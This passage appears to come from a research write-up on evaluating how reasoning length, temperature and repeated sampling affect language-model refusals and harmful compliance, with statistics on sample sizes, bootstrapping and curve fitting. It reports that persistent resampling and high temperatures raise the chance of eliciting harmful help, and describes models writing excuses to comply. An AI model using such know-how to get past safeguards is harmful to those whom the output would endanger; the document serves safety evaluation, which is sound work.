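
So the excuses do change the model's internal state. In a separate test, artificially raising perceived harmfulness just after the excuse produced more refusals, which suggests that the state affects the answer. But the rewriting test measured internal scores, not refusals, so it doesn't show how many harmful answers the excuses caused. Some excuses may have moved the scores without changing an outcome that was already settled, like most of the swings that Ri and colleagues found. Sampling 100 answers before and after each excuse would show how often this happens.

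The same kind of reasoning can be harmless in a model with different training. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with safety examples added, and found that as few as 50 were enough for it to refuse over 95% of harmful requests. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse for helping.

Yong and Bach fixed the thinking at 500 tokens in their safety tests, so their results don't directly measure the effect of length. They do suggest why a model might be safer with no thinking, since it then has no chance to write an excuse. A trace of 5,000 tokens might contain more excuses than one of 500, but it might also give the model room to reject them.

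### Changing the length of the same traces

Ri and colleagues ran the most direct test of length in these studies, which they report in an appendix. They cut each trace at a percentage of its natural length, forced the model to answer, and measured harmful compliance and over-refusal. They also made traces longer by blocking the end-of-thinking marker until the model had used an extra allowance of tokens. All 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 of the harmless ones contributed to every point on the curve, so a change in the mix of prompts can't explain its slope.

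Most of the models tended to become more compliant as the budget grew towards the natural length, helping with more harmful requests and declining fewer harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B helped with fewer harmful requests and declined more harmless ones. The earlier comparison of thinking on and off showed the same pattern, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. In that comparison, 70% to 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome.

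More thinking therefore changes the results, but in these models it mostly affects how readily they help rather than how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that switches its majority outcome on 30% of prompts has still changed a good deal by the standards of most safety tests, even if many of the switches cancel out in the average.

The curve also helps to interpret the resampling results. If the first 20% of a trace fixed every outcome, the curve would be flat from 20% to the natural end. Any slope there must come from prompts whose answers changed after the 20% cut, or from the interruption itself. Forcing an early answer can change how likely a model is to refuse, so the points below 100% may not match what the model would do if it stopped there on its own.

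Forcing the models to think beyond their natural stopping point made little further difference. This seems to conflict with the SAFECHAIN experiments, in which forced extra thinking made models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 safer on StrongReject. But SAFECHAIN used different models and prompts, its software could insert a word such as "Wait", and its judge scored the trace together with the answer. Ri and colleagues only blocked the marker, and they scored the answer alone. Repeating their procedure on the R1-distilled models would show whether the extra length made those models safer, or whether the inserted word or the scoring produced the gain.

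## How many responses to draw, and how to count them

A model that refuses a request once may help with it on the next try, and an evaluator who draws only one response per prompt can't detect this. With many responses per prompt, the evaluator has to choose between counting how often the model helps and counting how many prompts it helps with at least once. The two counts can produce very different budget curves from the same responses.

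### Temperature and seeds

Temperature can affect whether a model refuses because it changes the odds between competing tokens. If the model gives token $j$ a score of $z_j$ and $T$ is the temperature, the software picks that token with probability

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

Suppose an answer can plausibly start with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a helpful reply, and the refusal token scores 2 points higher. The software picks the refusal 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 88% at 1 and 73% at 2. The random seed initialises the software's random number generator, so a new seed normally gives a new draw.

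Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label across their 20 responses. The table shows the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds at a single temperature.

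| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

Labels changed even at temperature zero, where all five runs should be identical. Rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic probably tipped some close choices between tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B wrote exactly the same text five times for only 17.6% of prompts. The judge added some noise too, giving mixed labels to 9 of the 154 prompts for which Qwen2.5-7B's five responses were identical. Many of the changes were also minor. If partial help counts as refusal, the average share of prompts that changed over 20 draws falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. (Larsen capped responses at 512 tokens and used each model's default format. Qwen3-8B thinks by default, so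 some of its labels may come from unfinished traces.)

For Llama-3.1-8B, a single draw matched the majority label of all 20 draws 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends at least three draws per prompt, which is sensible for labelling individual prompts. But a budget curve is an average over prompts, and one draw per prompt estimates that average without bias. If the model refuses a prompt 70% of the time, a single draw will count it as a refusal 70% of the time, whereas a majority vote would do so more often than that. One draw per prompt can't distinguish a model that refuses every prompt 90% of the time from one that always refuses 90% of prompts and never refuses the rest.

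In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) reports that two models looked less safe with 100 draws per prompt than with three, but the number of draws probably doesn't explain the difference. On 90 prompts at temperature zero, with three draws each, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 for safety and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978. With 100 draws each, they failed 7.8% and 19.5% of the time. Extra draws make an average more precise but don't systematically raise or lower it. Gemma's score allows for about 12 failures in 270 responses, while a 19.5% failure rate predicts about 53. Chance can hardly explain that gap, so something else, perhaps the scoring, probably differed between the two tests.

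Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove noise, because this can change the quantity being measured. Suppose a model decides whether to refuse with a single token, and its chance of refusing varies evenly across prompts from one third to one. At temperature 1, its average refusal rate is 67%. At temperature zero, it refuses every prompt it was more likely than not to refuse at temperature 1, which is 75% of them. It is better to test at the temperature users get and average over draws.

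### The average and the worst of several draws

If a model helps with a harmful request with probability $p$ on each independent draw, the chance that it helps at least once in $k$ draws is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

At $p$ = 2%, the chance of at least one harmful response (the any-of-$k$ rate) is 18% for ten draws and 64% for fifty. The average rate is the right measure of how often ordinary use produces harm, while the any-of-$k$ rate is more relevant to a person who keeps asking until the model complies.

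An evaluator can't calculate the any-of-$k$ rate for a set of prompts from the average single-draw rate alone. If a model has a 2% chance of helping with each of 100 prompts, it will help with about 64 of them at least once in fifty draws per prompt. If it always helps with two prompts and never with the other 98, the average is still 2%, but it will help with only two prompts in the same number of draws.

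Real models fall between these extremes. In the SAFECHAIN experiments, Jiang and colleagues drew five responses from reasoning models for each of 60 StrongReject prompts. The last column of this table shows what the middle column would be if every prompt had the same rate.

| Model | Unsafe draws | Prompts unsafe at least once in five | Expected if all prompts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | 47.0% | 66.7% | 95.8% |
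| R1-14B | 42.0% | 73.3% | 93.4% |
| Kimi k1.5 | 27.3% | 58.3% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.3% | 21.7% | 27.8% |
| QwQ | 3.0% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The failures cluster on some prompts, so applying the formula to the average would overstate the risk from repeated draws. How failures are counted can also change which model ranks as safer. Sky-T1 does worse than R1-14B on average but better over five draws, though by only four prompts.

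Raising the temperature can increase the any-of-$k$ rate without increasing the average success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests from two Llama 2 models, at each of 49 sampling settings. The one-draw success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success climbed. At higher temperatures, many requests succeeded less often, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which made at least one success likely over 49 attempts.

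Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured both counts at the very high temperature of 2.0. They took the prompts that each of seven models refused at temperature zero. A single draw was still a coherent refusal 84% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. Within ten draws, however, between 14.5% and 38% of the prompts produced at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. (Such a response is not necessarily harmful help.)

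Studies sometimes compare the success rate from a single response with the rate of at least one success in many responses, as if the two were the same. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a paper that reported 89% success for one attack method, using the best of 392 responses per request, and 31% for another, using a single response. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds 1% of the time would succeed at least once 98% of the time. A budget curve would have the same flaw if an evaluator drew ten responses per request at short budgets and two at long ones, then counted a request as a success if any response succeeded.

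An evaluator with unequal numbers of draws can still compare budgets at the same $k$. If $c$ of $n$ draws for a prompt were harmful, the estimate for $k$ draws, where $k$ is no larger than $n$, is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

This is the chance that $k$ draws picked at random from the $n$ include a harmful one. With one harmful draw in ten, the estimate for five draws is 50%. Estimating the rate for more draws than the evaluator took is harder, because that rate depends on prompts whose individual rates are too low to measure. Broadwater found that estimates changed little after 20 to 50 draws per prompt, but a prompt that produces harmful responses 2% of the time will still produce none in 36% of fifty-draw tests.

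### Repetition multiplies the judge's mistakes

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a study from October 2026, shows how much the any-of-$k$ rate depends on the judge. It tested 50 harmful requests on Llama 2-7B, with no change to their wording, at a temperature of 0.8. With one draw each, none of them succeeded under any of three scoring methods. With 100 draws each, the results were:

| How the study scored the responses | Requests with at least one success |
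|---|---|
| No refusal phrase in the response | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model grading the answer | 50% |
| Informal check by a person | about 42% |

The 100% figure means only that every request produced at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some of these responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. The 50% figure is better evidence of harmful help because the manual check largely matched it. However, with 50 requests, it has a margin of error of about 14 points.

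A small chance of success per draw could explain the change from 0% to 50%. If every request had a 0.7% chance of success per draw, about half would succeed at least once within 100 draws, and a test with one draw per request would find no successes about 70% of the time.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently each time, will flag at least one of 100 responses for 63% of prompts, even if the model never helps. If the judge's false-alarm rate is 0.5% on short responses and 1% on long ones, the any-of-100 rate will appear to rise from 39% to 63% as the generation budget grows, while the average rises by only half a percentage point. For any-of-$k$ curves, a person should therefore check the responses that caused prompts to count as failures.

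### Equal responses or equal tokens

An effect of the number of draws can also be mistaken for an effect of length. Suppose each response has a 5% chance of harmful compliance, whatever its length. A budget of 16,000 tokens can produce one response of 16,000 tokens, with a 5% chance of harm, or sixteen responses of 1,000 tokens, with a $1-0.95^{16}$ = 56% chance that at least one is harmful. A plot that holds total tokens fixed would show risk falling from 56% to 5% as responses get longer, even though length doesn't change the chance that any single response is harmful.

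An equal-token plot can hide a harmful effect of longer reasoning. If longer reasoning raised the rate of harmful responses from 5% to 30%, one long response would still look safer than sixteen short ones.

To find out whether reasoning length changes the model's behaviour, an evaluator should compare equal numbers of responses. Comparing equal numbers of tokens measures what a persistent person could get for a fixed amount of computation. That comparison is useful only if the person's limit is on tokens. If a service limits the number of messages instead, sixteen short responses may use sixteen times as much of the allowance as one long response.

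The token count should be based on the actual length of each response. If a model refuses after 200 tokens, a user with a 16,000-token allowance still has 15,800 left for further attempts, so treating the whole allowance as used up would understate how many times they could ask again.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a larger budget raises harmful compliance from 10% to 15%. Researchers usually want a test with at most a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). With different prompts at each budget and one draw per prompt, the number of prompts needed per budget is

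$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.10\times0.90+0.15\times0.85]}{0.05^2} \approx 680.$$

Many safety tests are much smaller. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts per run, and estimates that it could reliably detect only changes of about 14 percentage points or more in the gap between the two refusal rates. A test of that size would usually miss a five-point change.

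Drawing more responses from the same prompts helps less than one might expect. If an evaluator draws $K$ responses from each of $m$ prompts, and the labels of two draws from the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, the responses are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mK}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent prompts. With ten draws from each of 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.7, this is 1,000 divided by 7.3, or about 137. Even 100 draws per prompt would raise it only to 142.

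Someone who treated the 1,000 responses as independent would report a standard error 2.7 times too small. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, provides clustered standard errors to avoid this mistake. Underestimated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that those from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

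### Using the same prompts at every budget

An evaluator with 100 prompts can measure the effect of budget much more precisely by using all of them at every budget. If each budget has its own prompts, one set may happen to be harder, and its difficulty will look like an effect of budget. With shared prompts, the evaluator subtracts each prompt's rate at one budget from its rate at another, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty.

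Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a difference $\delta$ in this paired design:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance, across prompts, of the true change between budgets A and B. The other terms are the noise from drawing $K_A$ and $K_B$ responses per prompt. The next table applies the formula to the rise from 10% to 15%. It keeps the correlation of 0.7 between draws and assumes a correlation of 0.9 between prompts' true rates at the two budgets.

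| | One draw per prompt | Ten draws per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts at each budget | 680 prompts | 500 prompts |
| Same prompts at both budgets | 260 prompts | 75 prompts |

Ten draws reduce the number of prompts needed by only about a quarter in the first row but by more than two-thirds in the second. Pairing removes most of the variation between prompts, so most of the remaining noise comes from the draws, and averaging reduces it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found the same pattern in comparisons of models. On a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between two typical models fell from 11 points without pairing or averaging to between 2 and 4 points with both.

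The benefit is smaller if budget affects prompts in different ways. With a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the numbers of prompts in the second row would be about 450 and 260. A pilot with several draws per prompt at two budgets would give a rough estimate of the correlation.

The error bars have to reflect the pairing as well. A simple method is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results:

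1. Make a table with one row per prompt and one column per budget. Each cell contains the share of that prompt's draws that were harmful.
2. Pick rows at random, with replacement, until the new table has as many rows as the original. Some prompts will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Calculate the average at each budget and the differences between budgets.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the values for each difference is its error bar.

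Picking whole rows keeps a prompt's draws together and preserves the pairing between budgets. If the test contains several paraphrases of one request, their rows should be picked together, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

The bootstrap fails when a model never complies, because every resample then gives a rate of zero and the error bar has no width. Zero failures on $n$ independent prompts is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about $3/n$, so 300 prompts without a failure can't rule out a rate of 1%. Comparing many budgets also creates more chances for a false finding. Six budgets make fifteen pairs, and *evalci* corrects for all of them, including any that a researcher might otherwise leave out.

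### What long budgets cost

If the budgets double from 500 to 8,000 tokens, one response at each of the five settings uses up to 15,500 tokens. Adding a 16,000-token setting raises the total to 31,500, so the new setting accounts for more than half of it. With 260 harmful prompts, 260 harmless ones and one draw at each setting, the full curve takes about 16 million tokens. Ten draws take 164 million. Models that stop early will use fewer tokens, but responses forced to a set length will use the full budget.

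Judging responses adds to the cost of generating them. Broadwater's responses averaged about 300 tokens, and judging each one took another 900, mostly for reading the prompt and response. Testing a model with 50 draws on each of 225 prompts would have cost about $0.95. A 16,000-token trace is more than fifty times as long as those responses, and a judge that scores it has to read all of it.

Long responses use more tokens, so it makes sense to draw fewer of them. Suppose the rise from 10% to 15% happens between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, with the same correlations as in the table. Drawing ten responses per prompt at each budget requires 75 prompts and about 12.8 million tokens. Drawing ten short responses and three long ones requires 103 prompts but only about 6 million tokens. Drawing one at each budget uses even fewer tokens, 4.4 million, but requires 260 prompts. Repeated draws are therefore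 most useful when good prompts are scarce, or when the evaluator also wants the any-of-$k$ rate.

Budget forcing can further reduce the number of tokens generated. The evaluator can generate one 16,000-token trace, cut copies of it at the shorter lengths, and then generate only the extra answers. The points on the curve then share the same early reasoning, which makes them more closely paired, but the bootstrap must resample all the cuts from one trace together.

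## Fitting a curve to the results

An evaluator who has measured harmful compliance at four or five budgets can fit an equation to estimate the rate at an untested budget. Almost any smooth curve gives about the same estimate between two tested budgets, but beyond the largest tested budget, the estimate depends mostly on which equation the evaluator picked.

Searches of arXiv turn up no study that fits an equation to refusal rates against thinking budget and then tests its predictions. Wu and colleagues use the term "inverse scaling law" to mean only that their trace scores fall as budgets grow, and they support it with plots and a lower bound. The evidence on how to fit such curves therefore comes from related research, mainly on how ability grows with training compute and how success grows with the number of attempts.

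### Candidate equations

Let $p$ be the harmful compliance rate at a budget of $L$ tokens. These are five plausible shapes:

| Shape | Equation | As $L$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | $p = A L^{c}$ | Passes 100% if $c$ is positive |
| Logistic in log budget | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + c\ln L$ | Approaches 100% or 0% |
| Constant risk per token | $p = 1-(1-r)^L$ | Approaches 100% |
| Logistic with a plateau | $\ln\frac{p}{M-p} = a + c\ln L$ | Approaches $M$ if $c$ is positive |
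| Curve that turns | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + c\ln L + d(\ln L)^2$ | Reverses direction once |

A rate must stay between 0 and 1, but a power law exceeds 1 at large budgets if it is rising and at very small budgets if it is falling. It can therefore describe a rate over only part of the range of budgets.

The logistic avoids the problem by applying a power law to the odds, $p/(1-p)$, which can take any positive value. When the rate is low, the odds and the rate are nearly equal (a rate of 10% means odds of 0.11), so the logistic and the plain power law are hard to tell apart. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that benchmark scores bounded between 0 and 100 tend to follow an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of training compute. This is only a weak reason to try the logistic for refusals, since training compute and reasoning length are different things. The logistic also assumes that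 with enough reasoning the model would help with every prompt in the test, or with none, which is hard to believe when the test includes some very blunt requests.

The constant-risk curve uses the cumulative-risk formula for harm in the trace and assumes the same risk at every token. The curve stays within bounds but can never fall, so it suits scores based on whether a trace ever contains harm better than scores based on answers.

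Allowing for a plateau adds a ceiling, $M$, to the equation, which the evaluator estimates or assumes. Ri and colleagues found little further change when they forced models to reason beyond their natural stopping point, which is consistent with a plateau. McDonald and colleagues point to another plateau in OpenAI's tests of a model that reads images. Attacks using altered images succeeded 46% of the time, and still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown. An equation without a plateau would predict that the rate falls to zero with enough reasoning.

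Results like those of SAFECHAIN, where safety fell and then partly recovered, require a curve that can change direction. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on reasoning tasks often rises and then declines as length increases. The equation in the table can describe either pattern near the turning point. Far from that point, it approaches 0% or 100%, so it is unreliable for long extrapolations.

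### Four curves through the same points

Suppose an evaluator tests 200 prompts at each of four budgets, with one response per prompt, and finds harmful compliance rates of 10%, 14%, 20% and 28%. Each time the budget quadruples, the rate grows by a factor of about 1.4. A power law with a growth factor of exactly 1.4 has an exponent of $\ln 1.4/\ln 4$, or about 0.24. The table compares this power law with a logistic, a logistic with a plateau at 40%, and a curve that peaks at about 37,000 tokens.

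| Budget | Observed | Power law | Logistic | Plateau at 40% | Turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 10% | 10.2% | 9.9% | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| 1,024 | 14% | 14.3% | 14.2% | 14.7% | 15.5% |
| 4,096 | 20% | 20.0% | 20.2% | 21.1% | 21.8% |
| 16,384 | 28% | 28.0% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 25.8% |
| **262,144** | | **55%** | **47%** | **35%** | **23%** |
| **4.2 million** | | **108%** | **67%** | **39%** | **10%** |

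The observed rates have standard errors of two to three percentage points, and all four curves are within one standard error of every observation. The difference in fit between the power law and the logistic is negligible. At 262,144 tokens, sixteen times the largest tested budget, the four predictions range from 23% to 55%. The power law passes 100% at about 3 million tokens and reaches 108% at 4.2 million, so it cannot describe the whole range, but it could still be the best description up to 16,384 tokens.

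These results exclude only one candidate, constant risk per token. Under constant risk, a 10% rate at 256 tokens would rise to 34% at 1,024, 81% at 4,096 and 99.9% at 16,384.

Even the right equation would leave a lot of uncertainty. If the responses are independent, the exponent of the best-fitting power law has a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 0.35. The power law's prediction for 262,144 tokens could range from 36% to 87%, and the logistic curve's from 34% to 61%.

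The exponent also depends on the floor or ceiling that the evaluator assumes for the curve, so it is hard to interpret if these aren't reported. Suppose the model helps with 5% of the prompts at any budget, and a power law describes only the rest. The exponent then rises from 0.25 to 0.37, and the fit is still within about one point of every observation. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes the same difficulty with training compute, where different assumptions about the level at which a model's error settles lead to different exponents.

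*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) includes an example of a misleading power law. It fits curves to a model's performance during training, which levelled off near 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. A power law, with its ceiling estimated from the data, put the ceiling at 1.0 when fitted to the range from 1,500 to 50,000 hours of computing. Starting the range at 5,000 hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. An S-shaped curve gave an estimate of 0.645, which barely changed with the range. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to the longest runs alone, which an evaluator is usually trying to avoid running.

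### How averaging can make a power law

A power law that fits the average results well may not describe the model's behaviour on any single prompt, because averaging over different prompts can produce a curve with a shape that none of the individual prompts' curves has.

Take the score for whether a trace ever contains harm, and suppose each prompt has its own constant risk per token, $\lambda$. For small risks, the chance that a trace is still safe after $L$ tokens is $(1-\lambda)^L \approx e^{-\lambda L}$, which falls exponentially. Now suppose the risks vary between prompts according to a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities that are mostly small. With shape $b$ and scale $\theta$, its density is

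$$f(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda^{b-1}e^{-\lambda/\theta}}{\Gamma(b)\,\theta^{b}},$$

where $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. To get the average share still safe, multiply each prompt's chance by the density and add up over all risks:

$$S(L) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda L} f(\lambda)\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{\Gamma(b)\,\theta^{b}}\int_0^\infty \lambda^{b-1}e^{-\lambda(L+1/\theta)}\,d\lambda.$$

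The remaining integral is a standard one and equals $\Gamma(b)\,(L+1/\theta)^{-b}$. The gamma constants cancel, leaving

$$S(L) = (1+\theta L)^{-b}.$$

When $\theta L$ is much larger than 1, this is close to $(\theta L)^{-b}$, a power law with exponent $-b$, even though each prompt still follows its own exponential. The next table uses $b = 0.5$ and $\theta = 0.001$, which gives an average risk of one in 2,000 per token.

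| Length of trace | Still safe, risks vary | Still safe, every prompt at the average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70.7% | 60.7% |
| 10,000 | 30.2% | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 10.0% | practically 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2% | practically 0% |

The high-risk prompts fail early, so the ones still safe at 100,000 tokens are nearly all low-risk. In the middle column, each tenfold increase in length eventually divides the safe share by about 3.2.

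The same process makes the risk per token appear to fall. Among prompts that are still safe at length $L$, the average risk is $b\theta/(1+\theta L)$, which drops from one in 2,000 at the start to one in 22,000 after 10,000 tokens, although no prompt's risk has changed. If the rate of first harm falls in successive windows of a trace, the model could therefore be getting safer as it reasons, or the riskier prompts could simply have failed already. An evaluator can't distinguish these explanations with one trace per prompt, but with many traces per prompt they can check whether the rate falls within a single prompt.

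Averaging over prompts can also produce a logistic curve. If each prompt switches abruptly from refusal to help at its own length, and the logarithms of those lengths are roughly bell-shaped in distribution, the average rate of help rises in a smooth S-shape. A reader could then mistake these sudden switches for gradual persuasion.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derived the related result for repeated attempts. Earlier studies had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts, both for language models solving maths problems and for people trying to get past safeguards. This was puzzling, because the same quantity should fall exponentially for a single problem. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the exponential fall on each of 128 maths problems and 159 harmful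 prompts. They then proved, under mild conditions, that the average follows a power law with exponent $-b$ only if the density of single-attempt success rates behaves like $p^{b-1}$ near zero. The gamma density above has the matching factor, $\lambda^{b-1}$. In both cases the long-run behaviour depends on the prompts with the lowest risk.

Their theory also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with an average that fell faster than any power law. Repeated attempts had eventually succeeded on every harmful prompt, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the decline. The exponent depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the model, so swapping AdvBench for HarmBench could change it.

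### Laws for the number of draws

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this result into a forecasting method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the success rate per draw varies between prompts according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of prompts with no success after $N$ draws then falls roughly as $N^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ describes how many prompts have rates close to zero. From 100 draws per prompt, they predicted the share that would succeed within 1,000 draws with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that one method of getting around safeguards succeeded less often than another on a single draw but more often within fifteen draws.

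*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) identifies when the share without a success falls faster than a power law. The share follows a power law if some prompts are almost perfectly safe. If even the safest prompt has some minimum chance of a harmful response, an exponential term takes over and the share falls much faster. A weaker model under strong attack showed the faster pattern, while a stronger model stayed close to the power law.

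The number of tokens cannot simply replace the number of draws in these equations, even though both measure computation. The derivations require draws that are independent and have the same chance of success every time. Tokens in a trace meet neither condition, because each depends on the text before it. Extra reasoning can also turn help into refusal, whereas extra draws can only add successes. A budget curve is meant to measure how the chance of success changes with the budget, but these equations treat that chance as fixed.

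An evaluator can still use both. If $p_i(L)$ is the chance of harmful compliance on prompt $i$ at length $L$, the share of $n$ prompts with at least one success in $k$ draws is

$$1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-p_i(L)\bigr)^k.$$

Fitting a beta distribution separately at each length would predict the effect of many draws at that length and show whether longer reasoning changes the average rate, the number of nearly safe prompts, or both. Two lengths could have the same average rate but very different values of $\alpha$, in which case a persistent user would do much better at one of them. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values depend on the chosen prompts and testing procedure, so the distribution has to be refitted when either changes.

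### Requested length or realised length

The choice of horizontal axis can change a fitted exponent as much as the choice of model does. In Verma's test of length requests, quadrupling the requested length made Qwen3-8B's traces only 1.7 times as long. A power law with an exponent of 0.24 against requested length would therefore have an exponent of about 0.64 against average realised length.

The choice of x-axis can reverse a trend. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied error-incoherence, the part of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between runs rather than from repeating the same mistake. For each question in a science test, they split the responses at the median reasoning length. The longer responses were substantially more incoherent, although the two groups had similar accuracy. Larger reasoning budgets reduced incoherence, but by much less.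 A curve fitted to realised length would therefore show incoherence rising with more reasoning, while one fitted to budget would show it falling.

The budget is the better axis for a fitted curve because the evaluator sets it. Average realised lengths can go on a second scale beside it. Replacing the budget with the average realised length in the equation is a rougher approximation than it appears, because the average can combine 200-token refusals with 10,000-token answers, and the rate at the average length need not equal the average of the rates.

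### Tokens or fraction of the trace

Some studies measure position as a fraction of each trace. Ri and colleagues cut traces at percentages of their natural length, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues plot their internal harm signals on a scale where the prompt runs from 0% to 100% and the reasoning from 100% to 200%. Fractions line up traces of different lengths at comparable stages. But the 20% point is token 100 in one trace and token 2,000 in another, so a curve on this scale doesn't predict the effect of a 1,000-token limit.

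The two scales can also suggest different mechanisms. Suppose a model has four equally common trace lengths, 200, 800, 3,200 and 12,800 tokens, and always settles its decision at the halfway point. The share of settled decisions jumps from 0% to 100% at the middle when plotted against the fraction of the trace. When plotted against tokens, it is 25% at 100 tokens, 50% at 400, 75% at 1,600 and 100% at 6,400, and these points form a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the model instead settled every decision at token 150, the jump would appear on the token scale and the gradual rise on the fractional one.

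Plotting the results against both token count and fraction of the trace is an easy way to learn which gives the simpler description. Only token count can be used to predict the effect of a product's settings, because nobody can set a limit at 20% of a trace that the model has not yet written.

### Few budgets, short ranges and zeros

Four budgets give little basis for choosing between equations. A two-parameter curve leaves only two degrees of freedom for checking the fit, and a four-parameter curve can usually pass through all four points even if the equation is wrong. Named effort levels often give only three points.

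The range of the data matters more than the number of points within it. Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, looked for power laws in the lengths of about 40,000 conversations in which people had tried to elicit harmful replies. They say that their horizontal axis "does not span multiple orders of magnitude", which firmly identifying a power law would require, and treat the result as indicative only. They estimated an exponent of 13.8 for harmless conversations, which would make a conversation of twice the length about 14,000 times rarer. Over a short range, many other steeply falling curves would look the same.

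The range of reasoning budgets is similarly limited. The worked example covers a 64-fold range, a little under two orders of magnitude, and Fu and colleagues' three effort levels covered only a twelvefold range. At the lower end, the no-thinking setting has a trace length of zero, which a logarithmic axis can't show. At the upper end, cost and the model's own stopping point limit the range. An evaluator should usually plot the no-thinking result separately and leave it out of the fit, since turning thinking off can change more than length.

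An evaluator can't fit a straight line to the logarithms of rates if any count is zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Suppose a model gives 0, 1, 2 and 4 harmful answers to 200 prompts at four budgets, each four times the last. A common fix is to replace the zero count with a small number, but the fitted exponent then depends on the number chosen. The exponent is 0.35 if the replacement is 1, 0.50 if it is 0.5, and 0.85 if it is 0.1. Dropping budgets with zero counts is generally no better, because it removes the results in which the model did best.

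Schaeffer and colleagues faced this problem with individual prompts, some of which succeed too rarely for the sample to include a success. They therefore fitted the whole distribution of success rates, requiring it to match the share of prompts with no observed success. On simulated data, this method estimated the exponent with roughly a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit.

### Fitting with counts

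The better approach is to fit the counts directly, using the binomial likelihood. If $y_j$ of $n_j$ responses are harmful at budget $L_j$, the evaluator chooses the parameters that maximise

$$\sum_j \Bigl[y_j\ln p(L_j) + (n_j-y_j)\ln\bigl(1-p(L_j)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

A zero count then needs no special treatment, because it contributes only the second term. Budgets with more responses automatically get more weight, and any parameters that put a rate above 100% at a tested budget are invalid. For the counts of 0, 1, 2 and 4, this method gives an exponent of about 0.65, with a 95% interval from near 0 to 1.3. The interval is wide because seven failures provide little information.

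This formula treats responses as independent. With several draws per prompt, an evaluator can use the beta-binomial version that Feng and colleagues used, which lets the rate vary between prompts, or get error bars by refitting the curve to bootstrap samples of whole prompts. Different types of request also need separate equations. *Output Length Effect on DeepSeek-R1's Safety in Forced Thinking* (2025) found that the relationship between length and safety differed between types of attack, so a single equation fitted to all of them might not describe any of them well.

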